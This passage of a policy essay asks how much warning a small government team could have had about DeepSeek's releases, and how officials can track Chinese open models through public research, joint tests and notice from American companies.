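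A small government team that read Chinese papers and tested new models could have given about two months' warning about DeepSeek, more than the 42 days Anthropic could have given for Mythos Preview. The team would not have needed DeepSeek's cooperation, and it could have shared its findings with any ministry or ally because the material was public. However, Alibaba released its own reasoning preview about a week after DeepSeek's, and little in the test results would have shown which company's app would become famous.

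Two months' notice would have helped with some responses but not others. The US House of Representatives restricted DeepSeek on staff devices within days of the market panic, so that step needed little preparation. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models took much longer and was published at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after R1's launch. If CAISI had started with the November 2024 preview, it could have had its methods ready and perhaps given government buyers an early view of the security risks, but it still could not have predicted how many people would download the app.

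Monitoring has since become more practical. The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave officials some warning about an open model outside the American framework before anyone could download it. Notice from American companies can also help, because the best open models have recently reached capabilities similar to those of closed American models some months later. Officials can therefore use what they learn about a closed model to decide what to look for in the next Chinese release.

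Public research is a less reliable source when a developer wants to keep its work secret. DeepSeek published its methods and let people try its models because it wanted users and recognition. A military laboratory, or a company that kept its best model for itself, could reach the same capability without releasing a paper or a preview. Officials would then have to rely on intelligence agencies or on the first signs that someone was using the model.
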